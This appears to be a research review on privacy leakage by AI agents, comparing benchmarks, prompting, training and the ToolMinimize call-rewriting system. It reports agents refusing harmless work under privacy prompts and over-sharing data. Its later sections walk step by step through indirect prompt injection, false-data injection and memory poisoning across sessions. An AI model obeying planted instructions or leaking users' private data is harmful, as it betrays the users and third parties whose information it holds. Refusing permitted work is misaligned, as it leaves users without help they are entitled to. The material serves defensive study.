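An agent can also be marked as leaking data when it follows an ambiguous instruction. In one of Goel and Gurevych's runs, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send Nora "a quick message with the remaining" items. The agent sent all twelve, including reminders about a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner, and the test counted four of the items as leaks. The agent did what the sentence literally requested, though most people would probably have left the plumber out of a status update.

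In a harder case from Guo and colleagues, a recruiting coordinator asks for a hiring update to send to a manager. The coordinator wants the source's wording kept for any "candidate-specific context that affects where someone stands". An agent running GPT-6 Astra included a note that one applicant had disclosed a misdemeanour record from 2017. This counts as a leak in the test because the manager may receive only hiring status and qualifications. Yet the note also recorded that the company had not finished assessing the disclosure, which could well affect where the applicant stands. Including the note therefore fits the coordinator's instruction but conflicts with the applicant's expectation of confidentiality.

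Human judges disagree about such cases too. When Guo and colleagues had a person check the labels for 50 tasks, the annotator accepted 94.3 per cent of the labels that marked a detail as protected. The exceptions involved unsettled norms. The annotator thought that hotel staff could reasonably receive some of a guest's preferences, and that a scholarship panel might need a detailed academic record. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with 599 annotators, found that pairs of annotators agreed 78.4 per cent of the time on whether a response leaked sensitive information.

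Benchmarks usually exclude cases that people disagree about. Guo and colleagues had a language model play three people, one distrustful of organisations, one pragmatic and one relaxed about privacy, and kept a detail as protected only if all three objected to sharing it. This makes the scores more dependable, although one model playing three roles is not the same as three people. But it also makes the scores weak evidence of how agents handle disputed cases. Expectations also vary by country, and Shao and colleagues' cases cover only US norms.

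### Measurements on older models

PrivacyLens was an early attempt to compare models' answers to privacy questions with their behaviour. Shao and colleagues built 493 cases from US regulations, privacy research and crowdsourced examples. They gave each model a nearly finished task, including the results of earlier tool calls, and had it write the final message. They also asked the model whether sharing the information would be acceptable. GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent of these questions correctly but leaked information in 26.4 per cent of cases. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8 per cent correctly and leaked information in 38.3 per cent of cases.

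The correct answer to every question was "no", so a model that objected to all sharing would have had a perfect score. The question scores therefore don't measure how well the models distinguished acceptable sharing from unacceptable sharing, but they do show that a model could object to a disclosure when asked and still make it.

AgentDAM tested agents on working copies of a Reddit-style forum, an online shop and GitLab, where programmers manage code. Each of its 246 tasks came with a chat, email or set of notes that contained useful information and irrelevant private facts. In one task, the agent had to approve a code change based on a conversation that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. Another model, GPT-4o, checked every action for the private facts, including paraphrases.

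Leakage ranged from 9.8 per cent of tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 45.9 per cent for GPT-4o mini. But no agent completed even half of the tasks, and Claude completed only 12 of the 114 Reddit tasks, where most leaks occurred. Its low leakage rate may partly reflect tasks in which it never wrote a post.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also report that models score much better on privacy when questioned about it than when working as agents, but the paper's main results show this gap for only some models. The paper's comparison appears to contain an error, because the privacy scores it gives for the working agents are identical to their task-completion scores. Using the privacy scores from the main results instead, GPT-4o scored lower at work than under questioning (63.8 against 91.5 per cent), as did GPT-4o mini. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same both ways, and the two Llama models scored higher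 at work.

In a study published in August 2026, Li and Xu looked at individual tool calls. They wrote 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office, and gave each model one or two suitable tools from a set covering weather, calendar, search, email and maps. Three models received every request twice, making 120 runs in total, once with a standard system prompt and once with instructions and examples on minimising private data.

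| Model | Calls with unnecessary sensitive data, standard prompt | Same, privacy prompt | Share of unnecessary items sent, standard prompt | Same, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% | 40.9% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% | 34.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

Most calls contained unnecessary data, but the models held back more than half of the unnecessary items they could have sent. Five kinds of request leaked data despite the privacy prompt: searches about addiction, child custody and bankruptcy, lookups of sexual-health clinics, and directions from home to a rehabilitation centre. In several of these, the sensitive fact is hard to separate from the request itself. For example, a map service cannot give directions to the centre without knowing the destination.

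Li and Xu chose tasks that naturally contain personal information, and all three models date from 2024, so these rates do not describe everyday use. The sample is also small. Llama's two percentages match 17 and 16 calls out of 21, so its apparent improvement may amount to one call.

### Measurements on 2026 models

Newer models still over-share, and they differ from one another much more than Li and Xu's three did. Guo and colleagues ran agents that used MCP tools on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and Salesforce. They counted a task as leaking if at least one protected detail reached someone who should not have it. The table gives results for seven of their 12 combinations of model and agent framework.

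| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
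| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Guo and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They had a model reword the requests to encourage leaks without openly asking for private data, then kept only the tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked. The leak rates are therefore better for comparing agents than for estimating how often a user's assistant will leak.

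That comparison weakens one of Li and Xu's conclusions. They called over-sharing structural because their three models did it at similar rates despite different safety training. In the newer test, agents that completed nearly the same share of tasks differed almost threefold in leakage, so helpfulness does not determine the leak rate. The framework also matters, since the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked data was 11 percentage points lower in Claude Code than in OpenClaw. Repeating each task five times exposed leaks that did not appear in the first run, so a single clean run is weak evidence that an assistant will not leak when it repeats the same job every week.

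Goel and Gurevych's test shows how refusals can make an agent look more discreet than it is. They gave 15 agents 117 scenarios and recorded both leaks and refusals. If *L* is the share of all scenarios with a leak and *R* the share the agent refused, then the leakage rate among the scenarios it attempted is:

```
L_eng = L / (1 − R)
```

Claude Opus 4.7 leaked data in 13.7 per cent of scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 18.8 per cent. The gap is wider among the scenarios they attempted, at 14.0 per cent for Claude and 32.4 per cent for GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4 refused 41.9 per cent of scenarios and Claude refused 1.7 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused none, included the required information in 96.6 per cent of its answers and leaked data in 98.3 per cent.

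These figures come from a simplified test in which the agent read the applications' contents as text and wrote one output. When Goel and Gurevych had Claude Opus 4.7 operate the applications on screen, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs that produced an output. Fourteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but the result gives no sign that the simplified test exaggerated the problem. As in Guo and colleagues' test, the scenarios came from a search for situations that cause leaks, and Goel and Gurevych advise reading the results as a ranking.

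### Prompting models to judge disclosure

A general instruction to protect privacy had little effect in PrivacyLens. GPT-4's leakage rate fell from 26.4 to 24.5 per cent, and some models leaked data even when the reasoning they wrote before acting mentioned privacy.

More specific prompts have worked better. The AgentDAM prompt told the agent which kinds of data were sensitive and included worked examples of reasoning about what to leave out. GPT-4o leaked data in 8.5 per cent of tasks with this prompt, down from 36.2 per cent, although Chaudhuri says in her talk that prompting "did not help very much". Task completion fell by 1.6 to 5.7 percentage points across all six models, mostly because agents refused harmless actions such as commenting on a post.

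Goel and Gurevych tried three prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. One told the agent to read only the fields the task required. Another gave it a short checklist covering necessity, the recipient, tone and the source of the data. The third made it name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. Average leakage among attempted scenarios fell from 51.7 per cent to between 15.8 and 19.0 per cent.

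All three prompts also increased the share of answers that included everything the recipient needed, from 63.2 to 86.3 per cent with the prompt about recipients. This differs from the AgentDAM result, possibly because GPT-5.4 had been refusing so many scenarios that clearer guidance could improve its results. Three models are too few to show that such prompts no longer make agents less helpful. DeepSeek still leaked in 29.1 per cent of attempted scenarios with the recipient prompt, down from 92.4 per cent.

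None of these tests involved an attacker. *GapLeak* (2026) found that telling agents to use the least data necessary only partly reduced disclosure on manipulated websites and also lowered task success.

### Training models to judge disclosure

Training could build this judgement into the model, so that it doesn't depend on a developer's prompt. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats disclosure as a reasoning problem. The model reasons about the context before it answers, and reinforcement learning (training by rewards) strengthens the reasoning that leads to appropriate answers. The training set had only about 700 synthetic examples. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a later account of the project, the method substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while maintaining task performance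 across several model sizes and families. The improvement also carried over to PrivacyLens.

Tamber and colleagues object to how that project calculated its rewards. The project checked whether the answer contained required strings and avoided forbidden ones. This check takes little compute, but it can miss implied facts. If the forbidden string is "cancer", an answer that names a cancer hospital only as "Memorial Sloan Kettering" would pass.

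PrivacyAlign bases its rewards on human judgement. For each of 1,350 tasks, annotators read two responses, marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, chose the better one and explained why. During training, the model writes *K* new responses to a task. A second model, acting as judge, reads the annotators' comments on the original pair and compares the new responses two at a time on a scale from −2 to +2. If *m_ij* is the judge's score for response *i* against response *j*, then the reward for response *i* is its average over all the others:

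```
r_i = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ m_ij,  summed over every j other than i
```

If there are three responses, a response that beats one of the others by 2 points and loses to the other by 1 gets a reward of 0.5. Tamber and colleagues report that small open models trained this way followed human privacy norms more closely and scored much higher on existing privacy tests for agents.

Whether such training preserves helpfulness depends on how well the rewards detect omissions, and the evidence on omissions is weaker than the evidence on leaks. Annotators saw the two responses but not the tool results or memories behind them, so they could easily miss a relevant fact that both responses left out. Their agreement on omissions was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.56 for leaks. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low figure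 mainly to how rarely annotators marked omissions (16.5 per cent of responses), and found majority votes more reliable than individual labels. Even so, a reward that detects leaks better than omissions could train a model to withhold too much.

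## Minimising data before it is sent

Prompts and training are meant to influence what the model writes. A developer can also edit the model's tool calls after it writes them. Li and Xu built a system called ToolMinimize that does this without changing the model or the tools. It runs between steps 4 and 5 of the agent loop, after the model has written the arguments but before any data has left. In an MCP system, it intercepts each `tools/call` message, removes the data that the tool does not need, and forwards the rest.

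### How ToolMinimize rewrites a call

Each call goes through four stages:

1. ToolMinimize detects sensitive items in the arguments. It uses more than 40 text patterns, a list of sensitive facilities, and rules that infer a topic from a profession, so "bankruptcy attorney" counts as financial information.
2. It gives the call a privacy cost and logs it, even if the operator has switched rewriting off.
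3. It decides what the tool needs. It marks optional fields for removal if they contain sensitive items. For required fields, it has rules for common kinds of tool. A weather tool gets a city, for example, and a calendar gets a generic event title. A general rule covers the remaining tools.
4. It rewrites the fields, using one of four operations.

| Operation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes an optional field | A weather call loses its note about a cardiology appointment |
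| Generalisation | Makes a value less precise | "1275 York Ave, NY 10065" becomes "New York, NY" |
| Substitution | Inserts a stand-in with the right format | The user's email address becomes "user@example.com" |
| Truncation | Cuts digits | A nine-digit US postcode keeps its first five digits |

Any of these can damage the task if the third stage misjudges what the tool needs. For example, a hotel's booking tool would accept "user@example.com", but the user would never receive the confirmation. By default, ToolMinimize blocks any call it cannot rewrite. The operator can instead have it send the original and log the incident, or ask the user to confirm.

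The basic version uses no language model and adds a median of 1.77 milliseconds per call, so speed is not an obstacle to using it.

### The privacy cost of a call

The cost of a call is a sum over the sensitive items that ToolMinimize detects in it. For a call to server *s*:

```
PC = Σ S(p) × E(s) × N(p),  summed over every detected item p
```

*S* is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. Direct identifiers, health data and financial data score 4. Locations, relationships and details such as age or occupation score 3. Habits, schedules and intentions score 2, and implied context scores 1.

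*E* is exposure, which depends on who runs the server. It is 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device, 0.5 for a remote server run by the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company under contract and 1.0 for an outside company without one.

*N* (necessity) is 1 if the tool does not need the item and 0 if it does, so necessary data adds no penalty, however sensitive it is.

In the weather example, the agent sends an uncontracted weather service the name and full address of a cancer centre:

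| Detected item | *S* | *E* | *N* | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre's name | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Street address | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Postcode | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Whole call | | | | 10 |

After generalisation, the call contains only "New York, NY". This is still a location, but the service needs it, so *N* is 0 and the call's penalty is 0.

The example works only if necessity applies to how precise a value is, as well as to its field. Li and Xu define *N* by field, so an item is necessary if the tool's schema lists its field as necessary. A weather tool needs its location field, so under a literal reading all three items would be necessary and the original call would already score 0. The example avoids this because its schema includes a note that the tool needs the location only to city level.

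MCP has no standard place for such notes. Li and Xu estimate that a developer could add them in 5 to 15 minutes per tool. Without them, ToolMinimize counts required fields as necessary and optional fields as unnecessary, and relies on its rules for each kind of tool to catch excess precision. The tool's operator writes the schema, and so can influence the result by making a field required simply to collect the data. ToolMinimize flags a schema that marks every field as necessary, but would not catch one that requires a single field too many.

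The sensitivity levels are also debatable. An email address scores 4, while substance use, classed as a habit, scores 2. Adding up the items ignores what they reveal in combination. Li and Xu intend the resulting score for ranking methods, and their ranking stayed the same under 110 changes to the weights.

The cost is much weaker as a measure of harm. When three language models rated the harm in 73 test calls, their ratings had a slight negative correlation with the cost (−0.26). Li and Xu trace this to email and message calls, which all had a cost of zero. When GPT-4o judged whether each item was necessary, the correlation rose only to 0.04. The raters had called nearly every case serious, which left little variation for the cost to match, but a 90 per cent lower cost still does not show that harm fell by 90 per cent.

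### Systems that block or review calls

Li and Xu argue that in the weather example, a system that can only allow or block a call must either reveal the cancer centre or lose the forecast. They place two earlier systems, Progent and PrivacyChecker, in this group, but both can do more than allow or block.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) designed Progent mainly to defend against prompt injection. It checks every tool call against rules on tool names and arguments, such as a rule that allows Slack messages only to Alice. Progent lets calls that satisfy a rule through unchanged and blocks all others. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent gathers information. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then compares the new rules with the old ones. Stricter rules take effect at once, but rules that would allow more calls need approval.

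When Progent blocks a call, it can return the reason so that the agent can try again. A rule could therefore accept only a city and state as a weather location, and the agent could retry with "New York, NY" after a refusal. This would achieve the same result as rewriting, though neither team tested it. It would be harder for an email, because matching text against a pattern cannot show whether a sentence about panic attacks belongs in the message.

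*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes PrivacyChecker, a prompt that applies contextual integrity. The model lists each data flow in a task by the theory's five elements and judges whether it is appropriate. It then leaves out the data in the flows it rejected or states it more generally. PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leakage rate on the 493 PrivacyLens cases from 33.1 to 8.3 per cent.

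GPT-4o's average helpfulness score also fell, from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. Helpfulness fell for all eight models tested, with only slight drops for some, although Wang and colleagues say the method does not reduce task performance.

The remaining failures show a weakness of leaving the decision to the model. DeepSeek-R1 still leaked data in 36 cases. In 18 of them, it had wrongly judged the data flow acceptable. In another 11, it had correctly judged the flow unacceptable but included the data anyway. Software that edits the finished call avoids this second kind of failure, because the model can't put the data back into that call afterwards.

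Wang and colleagues also tried PrivacyChecker as a separate MCP tool that had to approve a draft before the agent could send it. In 150 live tasks with Gmail and the note-taking service Notion, this version reduced the leakage rate of OpenAI's o3 model from 26.3 to 5.3 per cent.

### Detectors of personal data

Companies already use software to find and mask personal data in documents and logs, and they could also run it on tool calls. Microsoft's Presidio is a common choice. Presidio combines text patterns, hand-written rules and a model that recognises names, and can replace what it finds with a placeholder, according to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026).

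Such a detector may miss the most revealing part of the weather call. *SurrogateShield* (2026) compared Presidio with a new detector and listed facility names, street addresses and postcodes among the types outside Presidio's scope. Those three items made up the cost of 10. Coverage depends on how Presidio is set up, but a detector that looks only for identifiers would leave the cancer centre's name in the call even if it masked every address.

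Language models are better than Presidio at recognising sensitive data. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. For highly sensitive data, which included health, religion, criminal records and dates of birth, Presidio's recall (the share of items it found) was 0.07. GPT-4.1 reached 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.77, which means that even the better model missed almost a quarter of the items. The sample had only 40 records per language, so these averages are weak evidence about any single language.

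Masking too much is also a problem. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio found 75 to 78 per cent of the personal data in tutoring transcripts, but about three quarters of what it flagged was not personal data. It had mislabelled numbers in the maths problems as identifiers. In a tool call, the same mistake could mask an order quantity or an invoice number.

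Scores for personal-data detectors are hard to compare across tests because the tests define personal data differently. In work for the technology company Cisco, Hsu and Berlin (2026) relabelled a widely used set of examples for their paper *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*. In five categories, their stricter definitions removed between 59 and 86 per cent of the original labels. One removed label had marked the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though nothing else in the sentence suggests a passport. Their detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones.

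Even a perfect detector would not solve the problem, because it would not determine whether the recipient needs the items it finds. Hsu and Berlin leave that decision to the application that uses their detector. ToolMinimize's third stage is meant to make that decision.

### Measured reductions in privacy cost

Li and Xu compared ToolMinimize with other methods on 73 tool calls in 60 scenarios they had written. They simulated four models by making fixed changes to the calls, such as adding optional fields.

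| Method | Average cost per scenario | Mean reduction per scenario | Scenarios with valid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.68 | 0% | 100% |
| Best privacy prompt, simulated | 6.71 | 33.2% | 100% |
| Detector similar to Presidio | 4.29 | 27.6% | 100% |
| Blocking rule labelled "PrivacyChecker" | 0.47 | 73.2% | 3% |
| Looser blocking rule | 3.97 | 63.9% | 37% |
| ToolMinimize | 0.59 | 73.6% | 100% |

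The 3 per cent figure comes from a rule that Li and Xu wrote themselves, not from the published PrivacyChecker. Their rule blocked any call that would send highly sensitive data to an outside company. Such data appeared in 97 per cent of the scenarios, so the rule was bound to block nearly all of them. Li and Xu did not run Progent, but assumed that its result would fall between those of the two blocking rules.

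The prompt result also comes from a simulation, which was set to remove about 40 per cent of the items. In the earlier study of 120 requests, a real privacy prompt removed a larger share from GPT-4o's calls and a much smaller share from Llama's. The table therefore understates the effect of prompting on some models and overstates it on others.

ToolMinimize's two results in the table look inconsistent. The average cost fell from 11.68 to 0.59, which is a fall of 95 per cent, yet the mean reduction was 73.6 per cent. The difference comes from the email and message calls, 18 of the 73, which cost zero from the start. They barely affect the fall in average cost, but each one enters the mean as a reduction of 0 per cent. Four invented scenarios show the effect:

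| Scenario | Cost before | Cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 16 | 0.8 | 95% |
| Calendar | 16 | 0.8 | 95% |
| Search | 16 | 0.8 | 95% |
| Email | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Average | 12 | 0.6 | 71% |

The average cost falls from 12 to 0.6, or 95 per cent, while the average of the four reductions is only 71 per cent.

Li and Xu also ran 90 scenarios live through GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, which produced 307 tool calls. ToolMinimize lowered the cost by 90.0, 92.0 and 81.2 per cent respectively. These figures match falls in average cost, so they should be compared with the simulated result of 95 per cent, not 73.6. The live models also started from a much lower average cost, 4.10 against 11.68, because the simulated models filled in every optional field. The live calls therefore contained less unnecessary data to remove.

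The 79.0 per cent reduction on 25 schemas from public MCP servers, including those for GitHub, Shopify and Zoom, is more relevant to current use. None of these schemas had notes on what the tool needs, and ToolMinimize had no special rules for them. With ToolMinimize, the number of sensitive items that an observer could use to link one call to another also fell from 17 to 5 across 13 scenarios with several calls.

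### Data that the cost does not count

These reductions cover only the items that ToolMinimize detected. If it misses a phone number, the number is sent unchanged and isn't counted in the cost before or after minimisation. Recall for direct identifiers, the category that includes phone and Social Security numbers, was only 0.435 in the basic version, so more than half of them could be sent without affecting the reported reduction. Adding a model that recognises names raised recall to 0.739 and took another 26 milliseconds per call. Li and Xu calculate that, on worst-case assumptions, missed items could leave a cost of 4.09 per scenario, about seven times the reported 0.59.

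The basic version also misses unnecessary details in emails. An email tool needs a message body, so this version counts everything in the body as necessary. It assigns no penalty to a message that mentions the user's recent job loss for no reason, and ToolMinimize sends the message unchanged. This is a serious omission because Li and Xu found most over-sharing in free text.

They addressed this by adding a second model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each detected item is essential to the user's task. The mean reduction across the 90 scenarios rose from 71.1 to 90.9 per cent, and every email and message call reached 100 per cent. The 100 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4o decides both which items are counted in the measurement and which items ToolMinimize removes, so a mistaken judgement would not lower the score. The extra check also takes about 800 milliseconds per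 call and sends the sensitive items to another model, which may belong to an outside provider.

### Valid arguments and completed tasks

The 100 per cent "task validity" in the live test means that every rewritten call still matched the tool's schema and kept the fields marked as necessary, not that every task succeeded. When Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios on mock versions of the tools, 16 gave results equivalent to the originals. In the other four, all map requests, ToolMinimize had removed addresses that the tool required. In another 50 scenarios, modelled on PrivacyLens, the cost fell by 89.1 per cent, but only 60 per cent kept everything they needed.

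ToolMinimize also detected sensitive data in 4 of 20 harmless scenarios and rewrote the calls in 2 of them. Some correct rewrites may also inconvenience the user. If a therapy session, a scan and a job interview all appear as "Appointment", this hides the details from the calendar company but makes the calendar less useful.

In the map requests, privacy conflicts with the task, as it did in the earlier request for directions to a rehabilitation centre. The second model handled these requests better because it identified the addresses as essential and left them in place, even though this lowered the reduction from 100 to 80 per cent.

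Most tasks don't require an agent to reveal anything inappropriate, yet minimising data still tends to make agents less useful. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) wrote 265 workplace scenarios to test agents shared by several coworkers. An agent could complete all of them without inappropriate disclosures. Every system design and mitigation they studied reduced privacy violations but also made the agents less useful.

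Gupta and colleagues attribute that loss largely to the models' judgement, since the scenarios did not require it. Dividing data among several agents cut violations mainly because the agents shared less of everything, including what the task needed. The agents were also more likely to pass on inappropriate information if it looked relevant to the task. Judging more accurately what a task needs could therefore improve both privacy and usefulness, except in cases like the directions to the rehabilitation centre.

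### Minimisation against an attacker

Li and Xu exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so their results are not evidence that ToolMinimize stops an attacker. Its design suggests that it would stop some thefts and miss others.

ToolMinimize checks the data in a call, but not whether the user wanted the call or who will receive the data. Suppose an instruction in the supplier's email makes the office assistant send the contract thread to a stranger. The email tool needs a recipient and a body, so the basic version would treat both as necessary. It might also fail to detect the sensitive contents, because its categories cover personal data, not a company's highest acceptable price. The second model might classify the contract as unnecessary for sending an agenda, but only if the detector had first flagged something.

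The design should work better when a malicious tool requests personal data in an optional field, because ToolMinimize removes sensitive optional fields by default. If the tool's operator makes the field required, protection depends on the rules for that kind of tool. An attacker could also disguise the data. Of the ten kinds of disguise Li and Xu tested, nine still triggered detection and one evaded it completely.

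*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested a minimiser in which a language model reads the user's request, the tool's description and the tool call's arguments, then removes whatever the task does not need. The test used a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in the data an agent reads while it handles banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The minimiser reduced the attack success rate from 57.7 to 18.2 per cent. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 83.0 to 70.0 per cent, because it sometimes removed information the agent needed.

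The minimiser helped mainly when the attacker wanted personal details or other data unrelated to the task. Minimisation does little to stop an unauthorised payment, because the attacker needs only a recipient and an amount, and the payment tool needs both. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also assume that the tools are secure. Their minimiser reads the tool's description, so a malicious tool operator could try to influence it through that text.

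Blocking calls is a more direct defence when the attacker chooses the recipient. Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even though the test automatically approved every request to loosen the rules. The starting rates differ, so these results do not show exactly how much better Progent is than the minimiser.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within what the task allows. In the office example, the user has asked the assistant to email the supplier, so a rule on recipients would allow the message even if the supplier's hidden instruction had added the contract thread to it. To stop that leak, the system would have to check the contents of the message as well as its destination. Li and Xu suggest combining ToolMinimize with Progent or with CaMeL, which controls where data may flow, but they have not tested either combination.

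## Instructions hidden in the content that tools return

The supplier who plants instructions in an email is using indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach the model through content it reads rather than from its user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first systematic account of this attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper's central point, which is that when an agent processes outside content such as a web page, instructions hidden there can take over the whole conversation.

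### One attack from planting to export

Suppose the supplier wants to know the most the employer would pay, which colleagues discuss in the contract thread. The attack has five stages:

1. The supplier sends an ordinary email about Thursday's meeting and adds text telling AI assistants to include the contract thread in any reply.
2. The user asks the assistant to send the agenda. The assistant searches the mailbox for the supplier's address, the search returns the email, and the host adds it to the context.
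3. The model reads the planted text before it plans its next step, and finding the contract thread becomes part of the plan.
4. The assistant searches the company's files. Its credential covers the contract thread, so the file server returns it.
5. The assistant attaches the thread to the email with the agenda and sends it.

The supplier carried out only the first stage. After that, every tool worked as its developer intended, and the email went to the person the user had named. Checking each call separately would reveal little wrong.

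The attack can also fail at any stage. The search may return a different email, the model may not follow the planted text, or the file server may refuse the request. Success rates therefore depend on which stage researchers measure. In one of Kao and colleagues' tests, the coding agent OpenDevin found the target file and issued the command to copy it to an outside server. The copy failed only because OpenDevin ran in a container that blocked outgoing traffic. That run would count as a successful attack if researchers measured whether the agent obeyed the planted instructions, but not if they measured whether data leaked.

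### Why the model may obey

A model reads its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Markers show where the user's request ends and a tool result begins, but the markers are tokens too. A well-designed database application avoids a similar attack by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, so the supplier's email and the user's request both influence the next token through the same calculation.

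Developers therefore train models to give the system prompt and the user more weight than a tool result. This makes a model less likely to obey instructions hidden in a tool result, but it still can, and attackers can imitate the sources given the most weight. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ, a defence that trains models to resist instructions in the data they process, and succeeded in every case they tested. Most of their successful attacks on defences of this kind used text that looked like a system-level message.

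A stricter ranking also has a drawback, because the agent should follow some instructions in outside content. A programmer who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the steps in the program's README, the file that explains what a project does and how to set it up. The agent is useful because it carries out the document's instructions, but an attacker can add another instruction to the same document. Kao and colleagues call this the Trusted Executor Dilemma.

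Training a model to resist hidden commands may not teach it to judge what the user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection. Users asked an email assistant only to read or summarise messages, so it should have sent nothing. Some of the emails falsely claimed that the assistant had prior approval to reply. The original Llama replied to 54.0 per cent of these emails, and SecAlign to 88.2 per cent.

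The false claims explain little of that behaviour. The models replied almost as often to emails that merely invited an automated reply, with Llama replying to 49.8 per cent and SecAlign to 85.1 per cent. Both models were too ready to send, perhaps because the system prompt told them to act whenever it was appropriate. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 injections written by people. But when told to report suspicious content, SecAlign reported 54.6 per cent of those injections and Llama 89.8 per cent.

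### False information in place of a command

The supplier could get the contract thread without giving the assistant any instruction. The email might state that the user's manager has agreed to share the full thread. Attaching it could be reasonable if that were true, so the attack works by giving the assistant false information.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates a similar deception on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The user asked for a summary of the customer reviews on a page. Planted text imitated a "Read More" button but used the identifier of the page's real "Buy Now" button. The agent decided to click "Read More" to see the rest of the reviews.

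Detectors that look for hidden commands are poor at spotting such claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of them, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed an approval the user had not given or made a neutral request. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the false claims from the neutral requests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The test is demanding because the detectors saw only the email, which doesn't show whether the user gave the approval.

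### Text that acts in a later session

An attack can also outlast the conversation where the agent first reads it. Suppose the assistant saves a note from the supplier's email: "This supplier receives full contract threads." A month later, the user asks the assistant to send another agenda, and the host loads the note with the assistant's other memories, even if the user has since deleted the email. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes how an agent may save an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference and apply it after the original content is gone.

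Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, call this cross-session stored prompt injection. They divide it into four stages: the text enters the system, the agent stores it, a later session loads it, and it changes what the agent does. The success rate of the whole attack is the product of three shares:

```
success = (stored / attempts) × (loaded / stored) × (acted on / loaded)
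```

Their benchmark has 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. In each one, the agent received the attacker's text, the session ended, and the researchers deleted the conversation but kept the agent's memory, files and application data. A new session then began with a harmless request. Across five models, the attack succeeded in 41.9 per cent of cases. The shopping cases show how differently models can fail:

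| Model | Stored | Loaded, if stored | Acted on, if loaded | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

GLM-5.1 and Llama have fairly similar overall rates, but GLM-5.1 usually did not store the text and always acted on it once it was loaded. Llama stored almost everything and often failed to act on it. A safeguard on memory writes would therefore help Llama more than GLM-5.1.

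Attempts to plant false facts succeeded far more often (73.6 per cent) than attempts to change the agent's actions (35.5 per cent) or preferences (6.8 per cent). Xie and colleagues suggest that an agent readily accepts a new fact as background, while a new preference has to replace the criteria it already uses. The supplier would then be more likely to succeed by planting a false statement about who may see the contract than by planting a standing order to send it.

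Where the agent stores the text also matters. The planted text always reached the later session when the host loaded the store automatically, and about half the time when the agent had to search for it. Coding agents rely heavily on automatic loading. *Bad Memory* (2026) explains that Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw each start a session by reading a plain-text file of standing notes, which the agent can edit.

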